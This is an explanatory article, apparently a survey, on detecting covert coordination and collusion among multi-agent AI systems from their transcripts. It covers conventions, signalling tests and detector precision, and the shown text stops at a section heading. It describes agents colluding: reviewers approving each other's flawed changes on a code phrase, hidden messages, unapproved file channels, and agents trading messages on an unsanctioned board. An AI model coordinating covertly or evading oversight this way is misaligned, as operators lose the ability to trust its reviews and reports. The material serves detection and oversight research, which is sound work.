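# Detecting unscripted conventions and covert coordination in long multi-agent AI transcripts

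## What counts as a convention, a signal and covert coordination

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with software tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and reading the result. Companies now run many agents on one job, sometimes for hours or days. The agents read one another's messages and files, and their behaviour can settle into patterns that no designer specified. Most of these patterns are uninteresting working habits, but some let agents act together in ways their operators never approved. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation traded messages on an unsanctioned board. The evaluation group METR examined the case in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Detecting such coordination afterwards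 from the agents' records is a young field that borrows from the philosophy of language, the economics of cartels and computer security.

A rollout is one continuous run of an agent or group of agents, from the first instruction to the end. Its transcript is the record of the messages, the tool calls (commands an agent issues to other software), their results and, where the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out before acting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a complete record for a group joins each agent's own history with the messages that passed between them.

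### Conventions and signals

In everyday speech, almost any custom can be called a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave the word a narrower sense in his 1969 book *Convention*, and most later work starts from his account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007). Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in several ways that benefit everyone. For example, two friends, Ann and Bob, want to have dinner together but cannot talk beforehand, and neither cares whether they eat at Luigi's or Fabio's. In the table, the first number in each cell is what Ann gets and the second is what Bob gets.

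| | Bob goes to Luigi's | Bob goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nothing about the restaurants settles the choice. But suppose the two have met at Luigi's for several Fridays running. Ann now goes there because she expects to find Bob, Bob goes because he expects to find Ann, and that is enough to keep the habit alive. Lewis's definition generalises this. A regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when:

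1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone wants any last person to follow it too, given that the rest do;
5. there is some incompatible regularity about which everyone would feel the same, had the rest followed that one instead.

The members must also have common knowledge of all this, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions are arbitrary because each must have a workable alternative. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also work. Eating is universal but has no workable alternative, so it is not a convention.

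Nearly every part of the definition has critics. Margaret Gilbert objected that a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few of its members still send them. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore criticized the common-knowledge condition. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their words are still conventional because they could have learned different ones with similar effort.

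Burge's amendment is the useful one for AI agents because a transcript doesn't show what one language model knows about what another knows. But an investigator can check whether agents follow a regularity, whether they drop it when the others do, and whether something else would have worked equally well. A convention here is therefore a shared way of acting or signalling that works because others follow it, though a different one would have worked as well. It is unscripted if neither the prompt, the software around the agents, nor the designers specified it. Arbitrariness probably comes in degrees, as several of Lewis's later readers have argued. For example, claiming a file by writing its name is a more obvious choice, and so less arbitrary, than claiming it with a semicolon.

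Lewis used the same framework to explain how a signal gets its meaning. Suppose a sender sees whether it is raining and raises a red or blue flag. A receiver indoors sees only the flag and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Both gain if the decision suits the weather. Red for rain and blue for dry works perfectly, and so does the reverse, as long as both players use the same code. They can also get stuck with the sender raising the red flag in all weather and the receiver ignoring it, in which case the flag means nothing. A signal in the full sense varies with something the sender knows or is about to do, and the receiver acts on it. Even a phrase that appears very often in a transcript may not meet both conditions.

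### From a shared habit to collusion

Suppose four agents share a code repository and a list of bugs. The operator has told them to fix the bugs, to have another agent review every change, and to talk in one team channel, which the operator reads. After an hour, the agents are opening their messages with "taking" and a file name, and they avoid files that another agent has claimed. This is an unscripted convention because nobody told them to do it and another word, such as "mine", would have worked equally well. The operator should welcome it because it stops the agents from overwriting each other's work.

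A then proposes in the channel that C and D write tests while A and B repair code, and the others follow the plan. This is coordination, meaning the agents adjust their actions to one another, and it is entirely open.

Meanwhile B and D keep a list of slow tests in a temporary folder that the operator never looks at. Keeping the list helps the job, but it is still covert coordination, which covers any mutual adjustment that the overseer does not see or did not approve. The operator has some reason to care, because B and D could use the same folder to share other things.

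Now suppose that when A describes a change as a "small tidy-up", B approves it without running the tests, and A does the same for B. Both close more bugs, and the operator ends up with broken software. This is collusion, meaning coordination that benefits the agents involved, or their aims, against the interest of the operator or a third party. A and B can reach the same result without the phrase, or any other message or agreement, if a lenient review tends to draw a lenient review in return and a strict one a strict one. Economists call this tacit collusion.

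Researchers disagree on how much secrecy the word "collusion" requires. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and adds that intent may be hard to ascribe to simpler AI systems. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which builds a test environment where agents divide up software tickets, leaves secrecy out of its definition. It counts a coalition as colluding when its members coordinate to steer the group away from the objective the designers set, and measures the collusion by how far the group's score falls below its score in normal operation. This definition can be measured, but a score can also fall because the agents are clumsy, so a drop needs separate evidence of coordination. *Emergent Covert Signaling in Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Mahendrakar, 2026) argues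 that researchers routinely conflate convention formation, hidden messages, strategic ambiguity and deceptive coordination, although each calls for different evidence.

### Four places where coordination can travel

What an investigator should look for depends on the route the coordination took.

1. *Approved messages.* The agents discuss the plan in the channel the operator gave them. The transcript then contains the plan in plain words, and the only question is whether anyone reads that passage. Reid and colleagues rate this as the easiest form of collusion to detect. They also warn against training agents to avoid setting off the detector, because that rewards the less visible routes.
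2. *Unapproved channels.* The agents use a shared folder, a file name or some other place that nobody meant for conversation. The evidence lies in the tool calls: one agent writes to a location that its task gives it no reason to use, and another agent later reads from it. The text may be perfectly plain once found. Each agent's own transcript shows only half of the exchange.
3. *Hidden content in approved messages.* The message looks ordinary and carries a second meaning for those who know the code, the situation that Gustavus Simmons described in 1984 as the prisoners' problem. It leaves only statistical traces. Among wordings that would all have done, the sender's choice varies with something the sender knows, and the receiver's next action varies with the choice.
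4. *Actions alone.* The agents send nothing and respond to each other's prices, votes or approvals. Every single action may have an innocent reading. The evidence is a run of outcomes that independent agents would be unlikely to produce.

These categories overlap. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that a shared convention about how bids are phrased, when they are made or the order of queries can carry the few bits a group needs to coordinate. Timing, for example, is as much an action as a message.

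Investigators who rely only on agents' messages or only on their outcomes can miss collusion or find it where there is none. Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel and told some of the pairs to maximise their own joint reward. Some models plotted in writing but then mostly acted honestly, which the researchers call collusion on paper. When pairs had no such instruction, their advantage over their teammates was larger with the private channel than without it in 11 of 19 models. Collusion scores from a language model that graded the conversations rose by at least one point, on a scale of 0 to 5, in only 2 models. The researchers interpret this gap as hidden collusion, but the count is too weak to support that, since chance alone would produce a larger advantage in about half the models.

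*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that agents can coordinate without saying so. In one environment where collusion arose without instruction, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

### Why the search is hard

An investigator usually does not know what pattern to look for. Searching for "small tidy-up" is easy, but an investigator has no reason to suspect that phrase beforehand. Any regularity in wording, timing, file names or order of work could be the code, and if an investigator tests enough of them, some will look significant by chance.

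The pattern is also spread across several agents' transcripts. A's transcript contains a dull review request and B's contains a quick approval, and only the repeated pairing of the two is odd. The investigator doesn't know in advance which agents to examine together. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. Rose and colleagues treat the problem as one of statistical inference over all the agents together. They know of no single test that performs best for every size of colluding group and every signal strength, and they suspect that none exists.

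The length of the record is another difficulty. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. For the July 2026 material, METR's investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

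### Measuring a signal and measuring a detector

Mutual information says how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

and the unit is the bit. Let $X$ be whether A's request contains "tidy-up" and $Y$ whether B approves without testing, and suppose each happens half the time. If the two always go together, the phrase removes all doubt about what B will do, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, evenly in both directions, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they are unrelated it is 0.

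A positive value does not prove that B is reading a code. Perhaps A writes "tidy-up" when a change really is small, and B checks small changes quickly. Hammond and colleagues note more generally that two decisions can become correlated through communication or through a common cause.

A detector typically gives each rollout a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of collusive rollouts that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent ones that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random collusive rollout above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC includes performance at impractical thresholds, many researchers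 also report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as the share of collusive rollouts caught when at most 1% of innocent ones raise an alarm.

None of these numbers depends on how common collusion is, and the operator's workload depends on it heavily. Take 10,000 rollouts, of which 10 are collusive, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 innocent rollouts, which is about 100. Of roughly 109 alarms, 9 are real, or about 8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of rollouts is collusive, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

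$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\times\text{recall}}{\pi\times\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

Perfect recall would barely help here, because the detector would still raise 100 false alarms alongside 10 real ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make the numbers of real and false alarms nearly equal. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument for computer security. On a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions, a detector that missed nothing would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

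Detectors for AI agents also lose precision when the events they look for are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector with a fairly high AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions under attack, it raised about 12 false alarms for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, so precision measured in such tests is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives similar numbers for failed agent runs. A detector that caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 25% if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did.

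A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless cases it is tested on. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% when they changed only how many of the harmless sessions were difficult. For collusion, the difficult harmless cases are likely to be rollouts full of open teamwork and useful conventions, which operators want from a group of agents.

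In long transcripts, a low false-alarm rate per message can still produce a high rate per rollout. If a detector judges each message separately with a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in over 99% of innocent 500-message rollouts.

A precision of 8% is still useful. The 109 flagged rollouts include nine of the ten collusive ones, and reading 109 transcripts is far less work than reading 10,000. But the flags only help if someone reads the transcripts carefully, and Axelsson thought that security officers who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them.

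## Telling a new convention from a habit the models already share

When four agents all open their messages with "taking" and a file name, they may have picked the word up from one another, or, if they are copies of one language model, each might have used it without seeing the others' messages. The transcripts look the same either way. An investigator who mistakes a shared habit for a convention will find coordination in every rollout of that model, even where there was none.

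### The naming game

Researchers usually study how conventions form with the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995. The classic version, as De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, describe it, runs as follows:

1. Every agent starts with an empty list of words for some object.
2. The software picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener.
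3. The speaker sends a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
4. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it.
5. The software picks another pair, and so on.

The agents first collect different words, then their lists of words begin to overlap, and finally one word quickly replaces the others. No agent sees the whole group. The number of pairings needed to reach agreement grows roughly as $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ agents, so a group four times as large needs about eight times as many.

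In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a variant with rewards. The main setup used 24 copies of one model and a pool of ten letters. At each step, two randomly selected agents saw the letters in shuffled order and each chose one at the same time. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions, with both players' choices and payoffs, and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a population.

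The groups converged on a single letter with all four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds of 24 pairings each. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

Groups choosing from the whole alphabet always settled on A. Single Llama 3 agents with no history also chose A far more often than any other letter, so that consensus looks like a shared habit. Other results are harder to explain by habit. When the pool contained only Q and M, first choices were close to even, yet most groups ended on M. The table gives the figures from Flint Ashery and colleagues. Its last two columns come from a separate experiment on overturning a convention.

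| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that ended on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

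The researchers call this collective bias, a preference that appears in the group although single agents show none at the start. For Claude the evidence is thin, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents respond to longer histories. After one interaction, the agents treated the letters alike, nearly always repeating a letter that had matched and switching after a mismatch. But an agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. As M becomes more common, agents meet it more often and choose it more often.

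### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting groups in full agreement on one letter and making some agents always choose the other. The table shows the smallest number of these agents needed to get everyone else to switch. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q drifted to M without any such agents. The counts are rough because they come from ten runs per case, and only three for Llama 3. The threshold is between 10% and 40% of the population in theoretical models, and was about 25% in an experiment with people.

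The position of the committed agents in the network also matters. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents whose choices followed probabilities recorded from four language models. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones, and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. In a real transcript, a convention may therefore come from a few agents whose messages all the others read.

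### The training-data objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the models had formed conventions at all, partly because they found that the code cuts an agent's options down to the last matched word. This makes further matches on that word more likely whatever the model does. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defended the rule as a standard part of the game and added that it can't explain why pairs that first agreed on different words end up with the same one.

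*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) describes a later experiment without any such rule. It placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each had three partners. Every copy saw all ten letters at every turn and kept only a short memory of past results. The copies still settled on shared letters, although some networks split into several groups that used different letters.

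Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that models that seem to develop a convention may only be reproducing what they learned from research on such games. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

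Using invented symbols doesn't settle whether a convention is new because, as Barrie and Törnberg point out, a model can recognise the structure of a game however strange its symbols are. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already replaced the letters with random six-character strings, screened so that the model had no initial preference, and the groups still reached a biased consensus. That rules out a preference for a particular letter as the cause of the bias.

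The reply makes two better points. First, the literature gives no basis for predicting whether Q or M will win, because their payoffs are identical. Second, the models that recognised the game mistook it for a two-player one. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked them whether they faced one player or a population, they always answered one player. The advice to stick with the first successful letter suits two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters.

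Copying one's partner after a mismatch would not fix that. If a Q agent meets an M agent and each adopts the other's letter, the group contains as many Qs as before. A group of agents that always repeat their choice after a match and copy their partner after a mismatch would therefore never converge. Consensus needs something the recited strategy leaves out, such as choices that depend on older interactions.

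Recall still might explain why the agents try to match, and a prompt that awards 100 points for matching makes that hard to rule out. De Nobili and colleagues removed the rewards and the talk of a game. Their prompt gave the listener its list of words and asked whether to add a new word, yes or no. Groups of 150 agents running on three small open models reached a single word in nearly every setting. But whenever the listener said yes, the software made both agents drop all their other words. Under that rule, a group would eventually reach one word even if its listeners always said yes, so we can learn little from the experiment about what the models would do by themselves.

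An investigator can leave this part of the dispute open. People also learn from others that it is better for everyone to drive on the same side of the road, and the choice of side is still a convention. With a transcript, it is more useful to ask whether contact between these agents determined which form they now share. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose similar tests for social norms that ignore the agents' internal workings. They check that behaviour has become more uniform, remove the means by which agents affect one another, and rerun the system many times to see whether it can settle on a different behaviour. They judge that the naming game passes, though only weakly on the last test because of the collective bias. The three comparisons below adapt these ideas to transcripts.

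### Comparison with isolated copies

The investigator takes the prompt, task and files that an agent had when the pattern first appeared, deletes everything that came from other agents, and runs many copies separately. If a share $p_t$ of them choose form $t$, the chance that $n$ independent copies all choose the same form is

$$\sum_t p_t^{\,n}.$$

Suppose 90% of isolated copies open with "taking". Four agents with no contact would then all open with it about two times in three, so the shared word is no evidence of a convention. If the copies instead spread evenly over ten openings, four would agree on one of them only one time in a thousand. This calculation counts agreement on any opening, not just "taking", because the investigator would have noticed any shared word.

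Copies of a model can often agree without any contact. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of a model open questions, such as naming a city, and varied the reward. When matching was rewarded, two copies that could not communicate agreed 72% of the time on average, against 31% for pairs of people. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, against 4% for people. When neither was rewarded, copies of each of the 16 models also agreed more often than people did. By contrast, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave their model 2,000 prompts with no history and found its choices among the ten letters close to even. Two isolated copies would match only about a tenth of the time there, so widespread agreement after contact is much stronger evidence of a new convention.

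Different models are less likely than copies of the same model to make the same choice independently. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) had agents take a quiz in which each held only some of the answers. The agents shared a wiki with no search function or page list, so they could reach the same page only by typing the same title. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title with probability 0.30 and two copies of Gemma 3 27B with probability 0.64, but for a Qwen copy paired with a Gemma copy the probability was 0.054. If agents built on different models come to share an odd phrase, a habit the models already had in common is therefore a less likely explanation.

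Even in a mixed group, an outside cause can produce the shared behavior. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model that on its own contributed nothing to a common pot cooperated fully when grouped with four cooperative models, although it saw only anonymous labels. Those groups had an elected manager. In groups without enforcement that contained both Qwen and Grok, the other uncooperative model, the two drifted back toward contributing nothing. The manager therefore explains at least part of the cooperation.

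If isolated copies reproduce a pattern as often as the group does, the model, the prompt and the files are enough to explain it. If they don't, contact probably mattered. But an even split in first choices doesn't rule out a leaning, because a leaning may appear only after some history. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences.

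### Comparison between separate populations

Running several groups of agents from the same starting conditions can show whether a form is arbitrary, as a convention must be by definition. If one group claims files with "taking" and another with "mine", neither the task nor the model forces the choice.

An investigator needs to compare a fair number of groups, because a small sample can hide variation. Llama 2 groups settled on M in 36 of 40 runs, and at that rate ten runs would all end the same way about a third of the time. The groups should also have the same pattern of contacts. When Passaro and colleagues let GPT-4o agents interact with anyone, "she" beat "he" in at least 95% of runs. On sparse networks where each agent had four partners, "he" won in 71% to 100% of runs, depending on population size. Two real teams might therefore differ only because their members are connected differently.

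Identical outcomes are harder to interpret. Flint and colleagues found that larger groups choose more predictably, and that above some size every group that converges picks the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. Under Anagnou and Salge's rule, a pattern that always comes out the same way is not a norm, even if contact between agents produced it. That rule is too strict for detection, because an investigator would want to know about a private code even if agents reliably arrive at the same one.

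Rerunning a group for days may cost too much, and outside investigators may not have access to the model. Investigators can then compare parts of the group within a single long rollout, if those parts had little contact with each other. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, several letters remained in use at the same time in tightly clustered networks, although every agent ran on the same model with the same prompt. A phrase that is common in one cluster and absent in another is unlikely to come from the model alone.

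### Tracing adoption from agent to agent

Agents may start using the same form after exchanging messages without having copied it from each other. Suppose someone edits a shared instruction file and all the agents begin writing "taking" soon after. To check for imitation, the investigator finds the first use of the form and lists when every other agent first read a message containing it and when each first used it. If the form spreads by imitation, agents that have read it should adopt it more often than similar agents that have not, over the same period. If agents that never saw it adopt it just as fast, they are drawing on a common source. A permutation test can check the difference by shuffling the record to see how strong a pattern chance would produce. This method would suit the mailboxes that spread among OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

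The agents' choices can provide a finer check. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents with two simple rules, one that predicts a partner's next move from that partner's recent choices and one that repeats whichever choice has earned the highest reward. The first rule described the agents well, so the agents were following what their partners did.

Timing alone cannot rule out every hidden common cause, since agents that read the same messages often also do the same work. An experiment gives stronger evidence. Tan and colleagues noticed that Gemma copies wrote their answers on the wiki more often in large groups than in pairs, and suspected that the copies in large groups were following others' example. They took a page from a game with 64 copies and showed it to copies playing in pairs. The share that posted an answer rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large game, so the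 page reproduced most of the group's effect.

With saved logs, an investigator can restore a system to an earlier state and replay it with the channels between agents cut, as Anagnou and Salge suggest. If "taking" disappears, contact between the agents was sustaining it. If it persists, the agents may have had the habit before they interacted, or they may still have the earlier messages in their context. To rule out the second explanation, the replay has to begin before the word spread. Anagnou and Salge also warn against relying on what agents say about a rule, since an agent may apologise for breaking it and then keep breaking it.

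Copying a form it has read does not by itself mean that an agent shares a convention. Anagnou and Salge discuss experiments in which a model gave up a correct answer after its prompt listed other participants' unanimous wrong answers. Those participants were only lines of text and could not respond, so the model was following a script. For a form in a transcript to count as a shared convention, the agents should influence each other, or at least the agents that started the form should gain something when others adopt it.

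Agents can also coordinate covertly without forming a new convention. The prompt in Tan and colleagues' quiz forbade sharing answers and never mentioned that the other players were copies of the same model. Yet copies posted answers under page titles that other copies were also likely to try. Averaged over five models, a copy that lacked an answer got it from another copy's page 17% of the time in pairs and 56% of the time in groups of 128. For groups of up to 16, the behaviour of pairs predicted this rate to within a median of 2 percentage points, so the copies barely needed to learn from the group. A comparison with isolated copies would correctly classify the page titles as a shared habit, even though the copies used them to share answers.

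## Testing whether a signal carries meaning

A phrase that agents have picked up from one another may still carry no meaning. Researchers faced the same problem when they began training neural networks to invent their own signals, in a field called emergent communication. They could not read the signals, so they had to judge from the networks' behaviour whether the signals meant anything.

### Signalling and listening

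Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separated two things that communication requires. An agent shows positive signalling if its message $M$ depends on something it observes or does, $X$. In terms of mutual information,

$$I(M;X)>0.$$

A receiver shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour. Let $\pi(o,m)$ be the receiver's behaviour when it observes $o$ and receives message $m$, and let $\varnothing$ be a blank message. Then for at least one $m$,

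$$\lVert \pi(o,m)-\pi(o,\varnothing)\rVert>0.$$

An agent's messages can carry information that no other agent uses. Suppose A submits code changes, B reviews them, and half the changes are risky. A writes "tidy-up" on 90% of the risky changes and 10% of the safe ones, so the phrase carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a change is risky. But if B runs the same checks whatever A writes, the phrase doesn't affect B's decisions and communicates nothing between them. An investigator who studied only A's messages would still think the agents were using a code.

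Lowe and colleagues found that a trained agent's messages can predict its own actions even when they cannot influence the other agent. Two small networks played games in which a new table of payoffs appeared each round. Both networks saw the table, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Each network's messages predicted its own next action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between the two was about 0.20 on the researchers' scale, against 0.001 for random messages. The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery, so that no message could influence its recipient. The figure was again about 0.20.

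The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. When the researchers used separate networks for the two, the figure fell to 0.03. The receivers also had little reason to use the messages, since they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table. A language-model agent likewise writes its messages and chooses its actions with one network, so its wording will probably correlate with its next action whether or not another agent uses that wording.

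### Replacing a message and watching the receiver

The causal influence of communication measures listening directly. The investigator freezes the situation $s$ just before the receiver acts, inserts different messages $m$ that the sender could have sent, and records how often the receiver takes each action $y$. The measure is the mutual information between the inserted message and the action, averaged over situations:

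$$\mathrm{CIC}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_{m,y}p(m\mid s)\,p(y\mid s,m)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid s,m)}{p(y\mid s)}\right].$$

If the receiver acts the same way whatever it reads, the score is zero. The term $p(m\mid s)$ is how often the sender would send each message in that situation. If the sender nearly always sends the same one, the investigator should weight the alternative messages evenly. Otherwise the score will be close to zero even if the receiver would react strongly to a different message. In the games of Lowe and colleagues, the score was within 2% of its no-influence level in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

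Keeping situations separate matters because a signal can mean different things in different contexts. For example, "tidy-up" might lead B to approve changes to source files and reject changes to test files, while its absence has the opposite effects. If both kinds of file are equally common, the phrase and B's approvals will look unrelated over the whole transcript, even though every decision depends on the phrase. Real models can show a similar reversal. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, gave four small open models standard messages that stressed either mutual benefit or the sender's own interest. They estimated how likely each model was to switch actions between rounds. For Gemma, the choice of message moved that estimate by 12 percentage points after one partner action and by 24 points in the opposite direction after the other.

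A real message from another occasion is a better standard of comparison than a blank or meaningless one. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its usual input disappears, even if that input was useless. Meaningless input can also change behaviour. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, inserted computer-generated random numbers into a prisoner's dilemma between two cooperative copies of Mistral Large. Cooperation fell to about 0.6, from at least 0.85 in the other conditions. By the definition above, those agents were listening, even though the numbers had no meaning.

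Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show how much this choice matters. Their agents passed each other internal numerical states instead of text. On school mathematics questions, opening the channel changed the accuracy of the smaller of two models by only −1.00 percentage point. But a message about a different question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the message about the right question raised accuracy by 5.17:

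$$-6.17+5.17=-1.00.$$

Someone who only compared results with the channel on and off would have concluded that the messages hardly mattered. In the same test, the receiver did at least as well with a message it had generated itself. The content was useful, but there was no evidence that it had to come from another agent.

A more demanding test is to change one fact and predict the result. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent requests an entry from a table that only its partner can see, and the partner sends it. The researchers swap the entry and check whether the final answer follows the new one. If it does, the receiver is using the content rather than just being disrupted by an unfamiliar message. An investigator can test a suspected code the same way, by writing down beforehand which way the receiver's decision should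 move.

### Numbers as messages between language models

Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether language models would use bare numbers as signals. Two copies of a model each sent ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate, and nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. The agents used very few of the available numbers. In one game, 65% of the numbers GPT-4o sent were 5, which was also the highest payoff. The researchers recommend that monitors look for this kind of concentration because it appeared in all four models they tested, whereas the effects on cooperation differed between models. This is an easy first check but a weak one, because an agent that always sends 5 conveys nothing. Lowe and colleagues doubted the value of measuring the variety of messages for this reason.

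To look for evidence of listening, the researchers measured the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's action. They compared it with the values obtained after shuffling messages between runs. Each test covered one combination of model, game, number format and assigned personalities, and about 5% of tests would be significant by chance alone.

| Source of the numbers, in single-round games | Significant tests |
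|---|---|
| Random numbers from a computer program | 0 of 53 |
| Agents told to send a message in numbers | 21 of 60 |
| Agents told to output numbers, with no mention of communication | 23 of 57 |

Receivers clearly responded to numbers that other agents had written. But they did so about as often when the writers had no instruction to communicate, so the result doesn't show that the pairs shared a code. Part of the association may also have arisen because the second agent read the first agent's numbers before writing its own. The first agent's numbers could have shaped both that reply and the first agent's later choice.

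### Topographic similarity

Emergent-communication researchers often measure whether similar meanings get similar messages, as "red circle" and "red square" do in English. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, taken over all pairs of objects:

$$\rho\big(\{d_{\text{meaning}}(o_i,o_j)\},\{d_{\text{message}}(c(o_i),c(o_j))\}\big),$$

where $c(o)$ is the message for object $o$. A natural choice of distance is the number of features or symbols that differ. Both codes below give every object its own message, so a receiver who knows either code will never make a mistake.

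| Object | Structured code | Unstructured code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AA |
| Red square | AB | BB |
| Blue circle | BA | AB |
| Blue square | BB | BA |
| Topographic similarity | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Language models also invent useful codes that score low on topographic similarity. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-5.4 mini describe one of four objects to another copy using a few arbitrary symbols. Both copies learned the right answer after each round. Pairs that kept private notes and had 25 possible messages were right 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but their topographic similarity averaged only 0.10. Pairs with no notes and 27 possible messages scored 0.35 but were right only 66% of the time.

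A low score is therefore no reason to dismiss a suspected signal. Covert coordination might need only two signals, one for "approve this" and one for "check it properly", and two signals are too few to have any structure to measure. Talebirad and colleagues also report how much information a message carried about the target, which corresponds to signalling, and how much it carried about the receiver's choice, which corresponds to listening. Across their runs, the two correlated at 0.87.

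Their agents' notes show that some senders reused an existing message for a different object partway through a run. If an investigator pools the whole run, such a message can look meaningless even though it was clear at every stage. The researchers computed their main language measures on the last 50 of 200 rounds, and an investigator can similarly divide a transcript into shorter periods.

### Pairing agents from separate groups

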